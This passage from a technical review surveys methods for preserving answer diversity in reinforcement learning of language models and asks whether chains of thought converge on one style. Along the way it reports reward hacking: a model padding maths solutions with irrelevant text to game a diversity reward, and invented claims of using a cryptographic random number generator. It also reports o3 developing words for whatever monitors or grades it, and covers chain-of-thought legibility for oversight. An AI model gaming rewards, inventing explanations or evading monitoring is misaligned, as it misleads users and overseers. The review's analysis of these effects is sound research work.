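GRPO more than halved the smaller model's variety, while DARLING kept it and improved quality further. DARLING also outperformed a version of GRPO that gives extra reward to improbable answers. That version left the smaller model with 3.53 distinct answers. DARLING still combined quality and variety better than GRPO when the researchers varied the sampling temperature, so GRPO's disadvantage wasn't just the result of a poorly chosen temperature.

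Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores, rather than from its diversity reward. A reward model's scores are noisy, and when all the answers in a group are about equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the noise. Removing the division from plain GRPO raised its AlpacaEval score to 52.6%, which is more than half of DARLING's improvement. On the creative prompts of another test, ArenaHard, the change accounts for nearly all of the improvement: GRPO scored 61.1%, GRPO without the division 68.1% and DARLING 68.8%. But it raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the diversity reward was still needed to make the answers varied.

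The figures for distinct answers may make DARLING look better than it is. The NoveltyBench classifier that counted them was trained on the same human judgements as the classifier in DARLING's reward, so the two probably make some of the same mistakes. Having an independent panel of readers judge the answers would be a stronger test.

More original writing doesn't necessarily mean better control of character. DARLING's advantage in Claude's ratings was largest for being interesting and avoiding cliché. But when a prompt asked for a first-person story about an art student called Dani, the excerpt that Li and colleagues print from the smaller DARLING model is in the third person. The excerpt beside it, from a much larger Llama model and presented as the plainer writing, is narrated by Dani. One excerpt is weak evidence, but DARLING's diversity score doesn't check whether a story has the right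 narrator.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on 10,000 maths problems and tested them on four competition benchmarks. The smaller model's average accuracy was 26.9% with DARLING, compared with 23.4% with GRPO, and its pass@128 was 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. The larger model's pass@128 was 70.2% with DARLING and 60.0% with GRPO. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but pass@128 was higher with DARLING on all four.

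### Superficial differences can game the reward

A model can get a diversity reward without producing a new idea. Li and colleagues showed this by replacing the classifier in their method, DARLING, with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other answers. In open-ended writing, this version had about the same quality as DARLING but produced only 3.59 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with DARLING's 5.49.

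In maths, average accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's. The 4-billion-parameter model had learned to pad its solutions with irrelevant text, and sometimes to switch languages. After solving one geometry problem, it went on to discuss which parts had been hard, what it had learned and how difficult the question was. Such remarks are easy to vary and don't affect whether the final answer is correct, so adding them raises the reward.

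A classifier of meaning is harder to fool, but DARLING's own examples suggest that it can still be fooled. In one example, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets. Before training, the larger Llama model named Amazon all four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a long explanation. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, even though the user had said that no reasoning was needed.

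When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model chose 53 every time. The DARLING model improved on this, choosing 53, 73, 67 and 53. But three times it said that a cryptographically strong random number generator had produced the number, which was almost certainly false. These invented explanations may have come from the quality reward rather than the diversity reward, but in either case they could help repeated answers pass as different.

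### Crediting each answer's contribution to the group

DARLING treats two answers as either equivalent or different. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, a different team, use a graded similarity between 0 and 1, calculated from embeddings. If $m_i$ is the average similarity of answer $i$ to the others in its group of $G$, the diversity of the whole group is

$$D = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \log(1 + m_i)$$

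Each answer's credit is the group's diversity minus its diversity without that answer. The program multiplies this credit by a chosen weight and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. The researchers prove that an answer's credit always falls as its similarity to any other answer rises.

If the two bug jokes have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the diversity of the four jokes is −0.144. Without one of the bug jokes it would be 0, so each bug joke has a credit of −0.144. Without the counting joke, the remaining three would be more repetitive, with a diversity of −0.270, so the counting joke has a credit of about +0.126. The coffee joke gets the same credit.

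Adding credit for variety has different effects from multiplying by it. When all the answers to a maths problem are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero, but *SetPO* still favours the unusual solutions. When all the answers are wrong, it favours the unusual mistakes, at least in its basic form. This could help a model explore, but could also teach it to be wrong in more ways. DARLING avoids this because it multiplies, so a wrong answer's score of zero stays zero. In open-ended writing, the choice between adding and multiplying seems to matter less, since a version of DARLING that added the two scores gave 5.23 distinct answers.

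*SetPO* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on school maths problems and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. Adding the diversity credit raised average accuracy from 47.2% to 52.8% for GRPO and from 51.7% to 53.8% for DAPO. The paper also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The number of puzzles for which the model found at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of solutions it found to those puzzles rose from 2.3 to 3.5. The paper did not test writing, where people disagree more about which differences matter.

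### Training towards a whole distribution

The methods so far change what an individual answer earns. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, instead specify how probable each answer should be. In the version that includes a reference model, the target has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty with a coefficient of $1/\beta$:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

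Calculating the normalising term $Z$ exactly would require the reward of every possible answer, so a small extra network learns to estimate it from the prompt. Taking logarithms gives a balance condition that the program can check for one answer at a time:

$$\log Z + \log \pi(y) = \beta r(y) + \log \pi_{ref}(y)$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. If they are equal for every possible answer, the model matches the target exactly. The idea comes from generative flow networks, which researchers designed to sample objects such as molecules in proportion to their reward. "Flow" refers to probability, which starts at the prompt and divides among the possible answers like water in branching pipes.

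The earlier example shows how this differs from simply rewarding correct answers. The model originally gave two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, the target probabilities are 62%, 21% and 17%. Suppose training has overshot, so that the model gives the first answer 80% of the time. The mismatch is the left side of the balance condition minus the right.

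| Answer | Current probability | Target | Mismatch | Effect of FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 80% | 62% | +0.25 | Less likely |
| Second correct answer | 10% | 21% | −0.73 | More likely |
| Wrong answer | 10% | 17% | −0.52 | More likely |

GRPO without a KL penalty would give both correct answers the same positive advantage. FlowRL instead makes the first one less likely, because it is already too common. With such a small $\beta$, FlowRL would also bring back some wrong answers. At $\beta = 15$, the value Zhu and colleagues chose, the target probability of the wrong answer would be less than one in a million.

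Zhu and colleagues present their method as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution, but ordinary training with a KL coefficient of about 0.07 would have a target of the same form. They also prove that, on average, the basic version of their update points in the same direction as one that minimises reverse KL to the target. A correct answer that was rare in the reference model therefore stays rare, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed for KL penalties in general.

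The final method departs from this target because long answers made the updates unstable. It divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length, so two correct answers of different lengths may no longer keep their original proportions. It also corrects for answers that an older version of the model wrote. Without that correction, average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

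Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with GRPO and PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5 base models, and on the coding test LiveCodeBench for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | Coding, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
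| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% |

FlowRL's ten-point lead over GRPO with the larger model probably overstates its advantage, because GRPO training lowered that model's accuracy on Minerva from 27.0% to 19.0%. PPO also did better than FlowRL on AIME 2024 with the same model. The main evidence that FlowRL's AIME solutions varied more is that GPT-4o-mini gave them nearly twice PPO's diversity score. The experiments didn't test open-ended writing.

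### Covering every good answer

Zhu and colleagues use reverse KL because they can sample from the model but not from the target. Forward KL needs samples from the target, and it penalises the loss of good answers much more heavily. For example, if the target solves a problem by algebra 75% of the time and by geometry 25% of the time, a model that gradually abandons geometry eventually incurs a much larger penalty under forward KL than under reverse KL.

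| Model's share of geometry | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.01% | 0.29 | 1.74 |

Reverse KL never exceeds 0.29 here, so giving up geometry completely is penalised little more than making it rare. Forward KL grows without limit as geometry's probability approaches zero. Divergences with this property are called mass-covering, because a model can keep them low only by giving some probability to everything in the target. *The Choice of Divergence*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, argues for using them in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues describe methods of this kind as applying the penalty to problems that the model already solves often, where further training mostly reduces variety.

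The choice of target matters as much as the choice of divergence. Huang and colleagues consider a model trained with forward KL to match its own current distribution over correct answers. If its success rate is $\rho$, the divergence is exactly $-\log \rho$, so reducing it means raising the success rate. For any one problem, the update has the same direction as in ordinary reinforcement learning and differs only in giving more weight to problems the model rarely solves. If geometry has already become rare, this target does not make it more common. A mass-covering divergence can preserve geometry only if the target still includes it, for instance because the target comes from an earlier version of the model.

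*Beyond Mode Collapse* works within each group of sampled answers, so it can't protect a solution that is missing from the group. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem by storing old solutions.

Lochab, Li and Zhang's Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO, 2026) uses another target, which gives all correct answers the same probability, however common each was originally. This could raise the share of correct answers that use solutions the original model rarely produced, which a target based on that model can't do. As with MARA, though, making texts equally likely doesn't make the ideas in them equally likely. If the algebraic solution has 1,000 possible wordings and the geometric one has 10, giving every wording the same probability would make 99% of solutions algebraic. Giving the two methods equal probability requires a way to decide which texts are equivalent, such as DARLING's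 classifier.

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared UCPO, *SetPO* and several other methods on their five tasks. The alternatives improved some tasks but not others, while replaying stored solutions raised both accuracy and variety more consistently. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on embeddings or a language model's opinion. On the other hand, the comparison used a model with only half a billion parameters, and it comes from the designers of the replay method. They also found that a KL penalty strong enough to match replay's variety usually cost accuracy, except on tasks where the original model was already varied enough.

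### Learning variety from human answers

Supervised fine-tuning on examples from two other models removed most of the variety from Olmo 3 Think. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same kind of training can restore variety when the examples come from many people.

One way to compare a model's variety with people's is to divide the probability that two of the model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. If 70% of people choose one option and 30% choose another, two people agree 58% of the time. If a model always picks the same option, its answers always match, so the ratio is $1/0.58$, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

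The researchers tested four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to answer a question as a member of that group. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers sometimes moved the ratio further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B's median ratio started close to that level, then rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

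They repeated the experiment with programs that people had written for coding problems, measuring how similar the programs' structures were. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models' programs were less varied than the human ones, and the Qwen models' programs were more varied. Fine-tuning moved all four models closer to the human level. The human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

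A mathematical bound explains why this works with enough data. The gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed

$$\sqrt{D_{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

Supervised fine-tuning minimises this divergence, apart from a constant. If the divergence falls to 0.01, the matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The bound doesn't work in reverse, because a model can be as varied as people and still be wrong about them. For example, if people choose one option 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, a model that swaps those percentages has a ratio of exactly 1.

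The method needs a large sample of real answers from the right population, which is easier to find for surveys than for good stories. Neither experiment involved open-ended writing. The survey results are more relevant to playing characters than most work on reinforcement learning, since the prompts asked the model to answer as different kinds of people. But a ratio of 1 for each group doesn't show that the model distinguishes between the groups.

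### Does prompting recover variety that was only suppressed?

*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), changes only the prompt, which asks for several jokes, each with a probability, instead of one.

The method responds to a bias in preference data. As Skobelev and colleagues summarise the finding, people judging answers tend to prefer those that a base model considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learns people's preferences perfectly will learn this bias too. Suppose it adds $\alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y)$ to the reward. Under a KL penalty, the best policy becomes

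$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so two equally good jokes whose probabilities started at a ratio of 3:1 end up at 9:1. Asking for a list may avoid this bias, because even a very typical list of five jokes contains five different jokes.

When a new prompt brings back a missing answer, training can't have erased that answer completely. In experiments by Jang and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, a different prompt brought out variety that the models' usual answers lacked, which suggests that training hadn't completely erased that variety either.

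Even so, some of the lost variety may be gone rather than suppressed. Each item in a list depends on the items before it, so a model can include an answer to avoid repeating itself, even if it would almost never give that answer first. The probabilities it writes down may also differ from how often it would actually give each answer. Recovery can also be partial, as in Jang and colleagues' survey experiment. A fair test would compare the trained model's list with a large sample from its base model to see which answers are still missing.

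Recovery through further training is harder to interpret. DARLING raised the larger Llama model from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26, but it may have uncovered ideas the model already had or taught it new ways to earn the reward. In the survey experiments, the three models that lacked variety hardly changed when trained on the smallest sets of human answers. If their variety had only been hidden, a few examples might have been enough to bring it back, though a weak training signal could explain the delay just as well.

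Prompting a model for several answers also tests variety of meaning more than variety of character, because the model could give five opposing opinions all in the Assistant's voice.

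## Do chains of thought converge on one style?

Reinforcement learning often leads a model to write its chains of thought in one style, but different models can settle on different styles. A chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Rewards usually depend only on the answer, so the model can reason in any wording that leads to a rewarded answer.

Convergence could mean that one model's traces grow alike, that different models' traces grow alike, or that traces move away from anything a person would write. Controlled experiments show that one model's traces grow alike. Models from different developers also share habits, but those habits may have spread from one model to another. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning by itself moves traces away from ordinary language.

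### One format takes over

Most experiments start from models with undisclosed pretraining data, so it is hard to tell where a style came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained almost every model on general mathematical text plus different amounts of three sets of worked problems.

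| Dataset | Worked problems | Format of solutions | Source of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Code | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language | Llama 3.1 405B |

Each set has distinctive tags or formatting, so the researchers could tell which set a new solution imitated. They trained the models on GSM8K school maths problems, mainly with PPO, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then counted how often each format appeared in the models' answers to separate test questions.

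A 150-million-parameter model that had learned from all three sets was writing only in the TinyGSM format before it finished its first pass through the training questions. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. By the end of training, its pass@64 had fallen slightly.

One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, even on questions it had not trained on. Discarding wrong answers would not produce such a complete change. If 10% of the OpenMathInstruct1 solutions and 30% of the TinyGSM solutions were correct (both invented figures), keeping only the correct ones would leave about 42% in the first format and 58% in the second. The preference for TinyGSM had therefore spread across prompts, as a preference for one character might if the network gave its characters the same probabilities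 on every prompt.

The format a model converges on isn't always the most common or the most accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began reinforcement learning with a similar mixture of formats but converged on OpenMathInstruct1. This model's TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start, and it finished with lower accuracy than the model that switched to TinyGSM.

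Model size also mattered. A 1-billion-parameter model that had learned from all three sets converged on ordinary language, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. The paper suggests that larger models are better able to solve problems in ordinary language, while smaller ones depend on simple code. Reinforcement learning can therefore lead models of different sizes to different styles, even with the same data and reward.

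A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some solutions in ordinary language. Accuracy stayed about the same, and pass@64 remained stable. GRPO also led to a single format. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on correct solutions, caused only a mild shift.

Training also made solutions more uniform within a format. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM gradually came to use one kind of quotation mark for the notes at the start of its programs. The kind of quotation mark doesn't affect the answer, so reward can evidently strengthen a habit that occurs alongside correct answers without helping to produce them.

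### Random rewards can strengthen an old habit

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points.

Before training, the model reasoned in Python code in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training, it did so in about 90% or more, even when the rewards were random or incorrect. Before training, answers that used code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers, so the shift to code helps explain the gain in accuracy.

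The shift to code can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards produced almost twice that gain, so the model must also have become more accurate within at least one style.

Shao and colleagues left open in the first version of their paper how a random reward could strengthen a particular habit. In a 2026 revision, they attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which can amplify behaviour that was already common. This fits the earlier finding that clipping can lower entropy even under random rewards.

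The same rewards usually brought little improvement to Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues think the families differ because their pretraining gave them different habits.

Other researchers suspect that the gains come from memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such results are unreliable because test problems leaked into the training data (data contamination). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a switch inside the network from reasoning to memorisation. The paper counts a question as leaked if the model answers it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, but this would also include questions the model had learned to reason through.

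Some of Shao and colleagues' own results fit the memorisation account. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Memorisation could explain much of the improvement in test scores, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote more code. There is therefore better evidence that training strengthened an existing style than that this style improved the model's reasoning.

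### Self-checking and mixed languages

Large reasoning models also have recognisable habits. Many write "wait" before they recheck a step. The model Zhang and colleagues trained usually began with "Alright", and that word alone made the base model more accurate.

Stock phrases can also make traces look more alike than they are. "Wait" is often a forking token, so two traces that both contain it may go on to check different steps or try different methods. Counting such words is therefore a poor measure of how similar the reasoning is.

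The developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The base model's training data included many languages, especially English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning in a more human style. They then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language.

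The language reward slightly reduced the model's performance. Mixing languages may therefore have helped the model a little, though adding any objective can reduce accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of languages a model uses. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, as GRPO training progressed, models went back to reasoning in the language that dominated their pretraining. Their performance in languages with less training data fell sharply.

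R1-Zero mixed languages within a trace, whereas these models lost variety across prompts, reasoning in the same language even when the questions were in different ones. A model that used the same mixture of English and Chinese for every question would do both, since each trace would contain two languages but all its traces would share one style.

### The odd vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 wrote some of the strangest published chains of thought. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes examples in which the model repeats words such as "vantage", "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" with no apparent meaning. After one such loop, the model writes "Ok I'm going insane" and returns to the problem.

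Other words take on a meaning different from their usual one. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 from part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to mean whatever might be monitoring or grading it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for a range of things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. In five test scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

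This is direct evidence that word use can change during reinforcement learning. But traces from before o3's safety training contain far fewer of the meaningless loops, which suggests that later training produced most of them. That training included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text, so traces from the finished model don't show the effects of reinforcement learning alone.

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange traces and suggests ways to tell some of them apart. Removing the odd words should make the model much worse at solving problems if they form a more efficient language, but should make little difference if they are useless by-products. The words might also help by filling the recent context with unrelated text, so that the model stops repeating its earlier ideas, in which case other unrelated text should work about as well.

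By-products can arise easily under GRPO because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model happens to repeat "illusions" ten times in a correct solution, training reinforces the repetition along with the useful steps. Meta's report on its Code World Model, quoted in a reply to 1a3orn, describes a similar effect. Gibberish usually lowered rewards and became rarer early in training, but it could become more common later if some answers containing it succeeded.

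Strange words might help a model even if their usual meanings play no part in the reasoning. In another reply, Jose suggests that performance would fall slightly without them. Removing words also leaves the model with text unlike what it normally writes, which could harm performance regardless of what the words do.

### How often are traces unreadable?

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had GPT-4o score how hard traces from several models were to read, with higher scores for less readable text. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for the Qwen model QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models distilled from R1.

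The figure for R1 depended heavily on which company ran the model. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited* (2026), the writer nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code but a different provider. Both versions used the first 100 science questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options, and R1 answered each question three times.

| | Jose's provider (Targon) | Second provider (Novita) |
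|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second provider's version was easier to read and more accurate. On questions where the first provider's traces had an average score of at least 7, the first provider's version was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the second's. Both providers appear to have run the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the first provider set up the model incorrectly.

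Jose found the new results convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose also acknowledged that the grader sometimes gave high scores to reasoning that was hard to follow but still legible. The results for Qwen may depend less on the provider, though Jose was not confident of this. The new experiment didn't include R1-Zero, so it doesn't show whether that model's score is reliable.

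Nostalgebraist concluded that the unreadable text was not helping R1 reach the right answer. Jose replied that it might still be useful to the model, even if readable reasoning would work better. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose had found very little overall relationship between readability and accuracy. Readable traces were more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

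### Is drift from ordinary language the default?

The dispute over R1 is part of a wider disagreement about outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. Some researchers expect a model's language to drift under such rewards unless developers prevent it, because nothing in the reward keeps a word's meaning fixed.

Their best evidence is o3's changing vocabulary, along with R1-Zero's mixed languages and Meta's gibberish. They also point to GPT-5.3-Codex, which wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. They think developers who produce more readable models have probably trained them on readable reasoning or rewarded them for it.

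Others think o3's style reflects peculiarities of OpenAI's training. Most other developers' models, including some more capable than o3, write much more ordinary prose. On this view, the reward doesn't constrain the style of reasoning much, so it depends on how the model wrote when reinforcement learning began and on details of the training.

DeepSeek-V3.2 uses shorthand that can look like a new language but isn't one. Its developers penalized long answers, and late in its traces it drops verbs and spaces and uses new abbreviations. In one puzzle about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each of these abbreviations takes two tokens, though the full word takes only one. One passage was 92 tokens long with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words.

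A code that had evolved to save tokens should not use more of them, so imitation of people's hurried notes is a better explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 occasionally even replaces a Chinese character with another that sounds the same, a common mistake when people type Chinese phonetically. These examples are good evidence that this model has not developed a new, more efficient language, but they don't rule out the gradual changes of meaning found in o3.

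Comparing released models can't settle the dispute because developers rarely disclose everything that influenced a model's reasoning text. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the language models grading answers in some of OpenAI's recent training runs also saw the reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Even when graders can't see the reasoning, a model may begin reinforcement learning with a readable style learned from an earlier model's traces.

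This makes it hard to test the claim that drift is the default. If a readable trace can always be explained by hidden pressure from the developers, no released model could count against the claim. A better test would start from several open base models, reward only final answers and track how the models use particular words during training. Existing evidence shows that drift can happen, but not how often it would happen without countermeasures.

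### Learning a style from another model

Two models can write alike because reinforcement learning led both to the same style, or because one learned from the other's traces (distillation). Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 before its own reinforcement learning. If it writes "wait" as often as they do, that is little evidence that reinforcement learning produces the habit independently.

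Distillation also complicates comparisons between generations of models from the same developer. Participants in the dispute over drift suspect that OpenAI trained some of its later models on o3's traces. If so, finding similar oddities in five of those models would be hardly more informative than finding them in one, because they would all come from o3.

Experiments without a shared teacher during post-training give less reason to expect a universal style. Zhao and colleagues' small and large models settled on different formats, and spurious rewards that strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's code reasoning did little for other model families. Models may still converge on broad strategies that work well, such as checking an answer, but express them differently.

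Once a model has a style of reasoning, prompting may not change it easily. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that models often fail to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, and that this gets worse with more reinforcement learning.

### A rewarded habit can spread between personalities

Verbal habits can also spread within a model, from the setting where training rewards them to other settings. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

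OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problems.

The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using that personality. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses that mentioned them had doubled from 10% to 20%, the share of other responses that did so might have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

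Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs probably spread the habit further. Reinforcement learning made the creatures more common, and some of the resulting texts were then used for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has not measured how much of the spread came from each kind of training.

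This case shows that rewarding one character can change how others speak, but it doesn't show that the characters merged. Going by the figures for ChatGPT, Nerdy still mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of the system.

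## Can one chain of thought contain several characters?

A chain of thought can read like a conversation in which one voice proposes a solution and another objects. Reinforcement learning can make such exchanges more common. It is much less certain that the voices are characters, meaning simulated speakers with stable traits. With existing methods, it is hard to distinguish two speakers from one speaker who is reconsidering.

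*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the main case that one chain of thought can contain several speakers. It proposes that reasoning models do well partly because they simulate a discussion between perspectives with different personalities and expertise.

### Counting conversational behaviour

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in science, maths, logic and instruction following, and each model wrote one reasoning trace per problem. They mainly compared a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model built from the same base: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The prompt asked the instruction-tuned models to reason before answering, so that they also produced traces.

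Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. The table shows how many more traces, in percentage points, contained a behaviour more than once, after adjusting for the problem and trace length.

| Behaviour | Example | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | "Why...? Because..." | +34.5 | +45.9 |
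| Shift of perspective | Trying another approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "Combining these insights..." | +19.1 | +34.4 |

R1's difference in conflict is not statistically significant, which fits poorly with a theory based on debate. On a separate measure, however, R1 expressed disagreement, antagonism or tension more often, by 16.2 points. Conversational behaviour was also more frequent on harder problems. Traces averaged 7.1 shifts of perspective on GPQA Diamond's science questions, compared with 1.5 on simple true-or-false logic problems.

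### How the judge identified voices

Gemini also divided each trace into perspectives, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one and described its expertise. It found five perspectives in R1's trace for a chemistry problem, including a planner, an expert who recalled similar reactions and a sceptical verifier. The review *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from one of the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4.

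For each trace, Kim and colleagues calculated how widely the perspectives differed on five personality traits. The table gives the estimated difference in this spread between each reasoning model and its counterpart, adjusted for the number of perspectives.

| Trait | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.57 | +0.83 |
| Agreeableness | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Openness | +0.11 | +0.27 |
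| Extraversion | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.29 | −0.40 |

The voices in a reasoning model's trace differed more in how anxious and critical they seemed, but less in how hard-working they were. Kim and colleagues compare this to research on human teams, which perform better when their members vary in extraversion and neuroticism and worse when they vary in conscientiousness.

They tested the judge on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its average accuracy was 73% when weighted by the number of voices it found in the models' traces, so it would attribute about a quarter of the words to the wrong speaker even in a real conversation.

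Every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show how often the judge splits one speaker into several. The judge's instructions make that mistake likely, because they treat each identifiable shift as a boundary and list "but", "wait", "actually", corrections, and moves from calculating to checking as possible signs of a new perspective. Someone who solves a problem alone and then writes "wait, let me check" would count as two speakers. Transcripts of individuals thinking aloud would be a better control.

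The personality differences could arise in the same way. The questionnaire items for agreeableness include whether a speaker is trusting or finds fault, and those for neuroticism include whether the speaker is relaxed or gets nervous. Correcting an error counts as finding fault, expressing doubt sounds nervous, and both seem thorough. A single careful solver could therefore produce the whole pattern in the table. According to the review, the personality ratings are also less well validated than the judge's other measurements.

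A voice would more plausibly be a character if its traits persisted when its task changed, for example if the sceptic were still sceptical while doing a routine calculation. This is hard to test with the judge's method, because the judge uses the task to identify who is speaking.

### Strengthening a conversational feature

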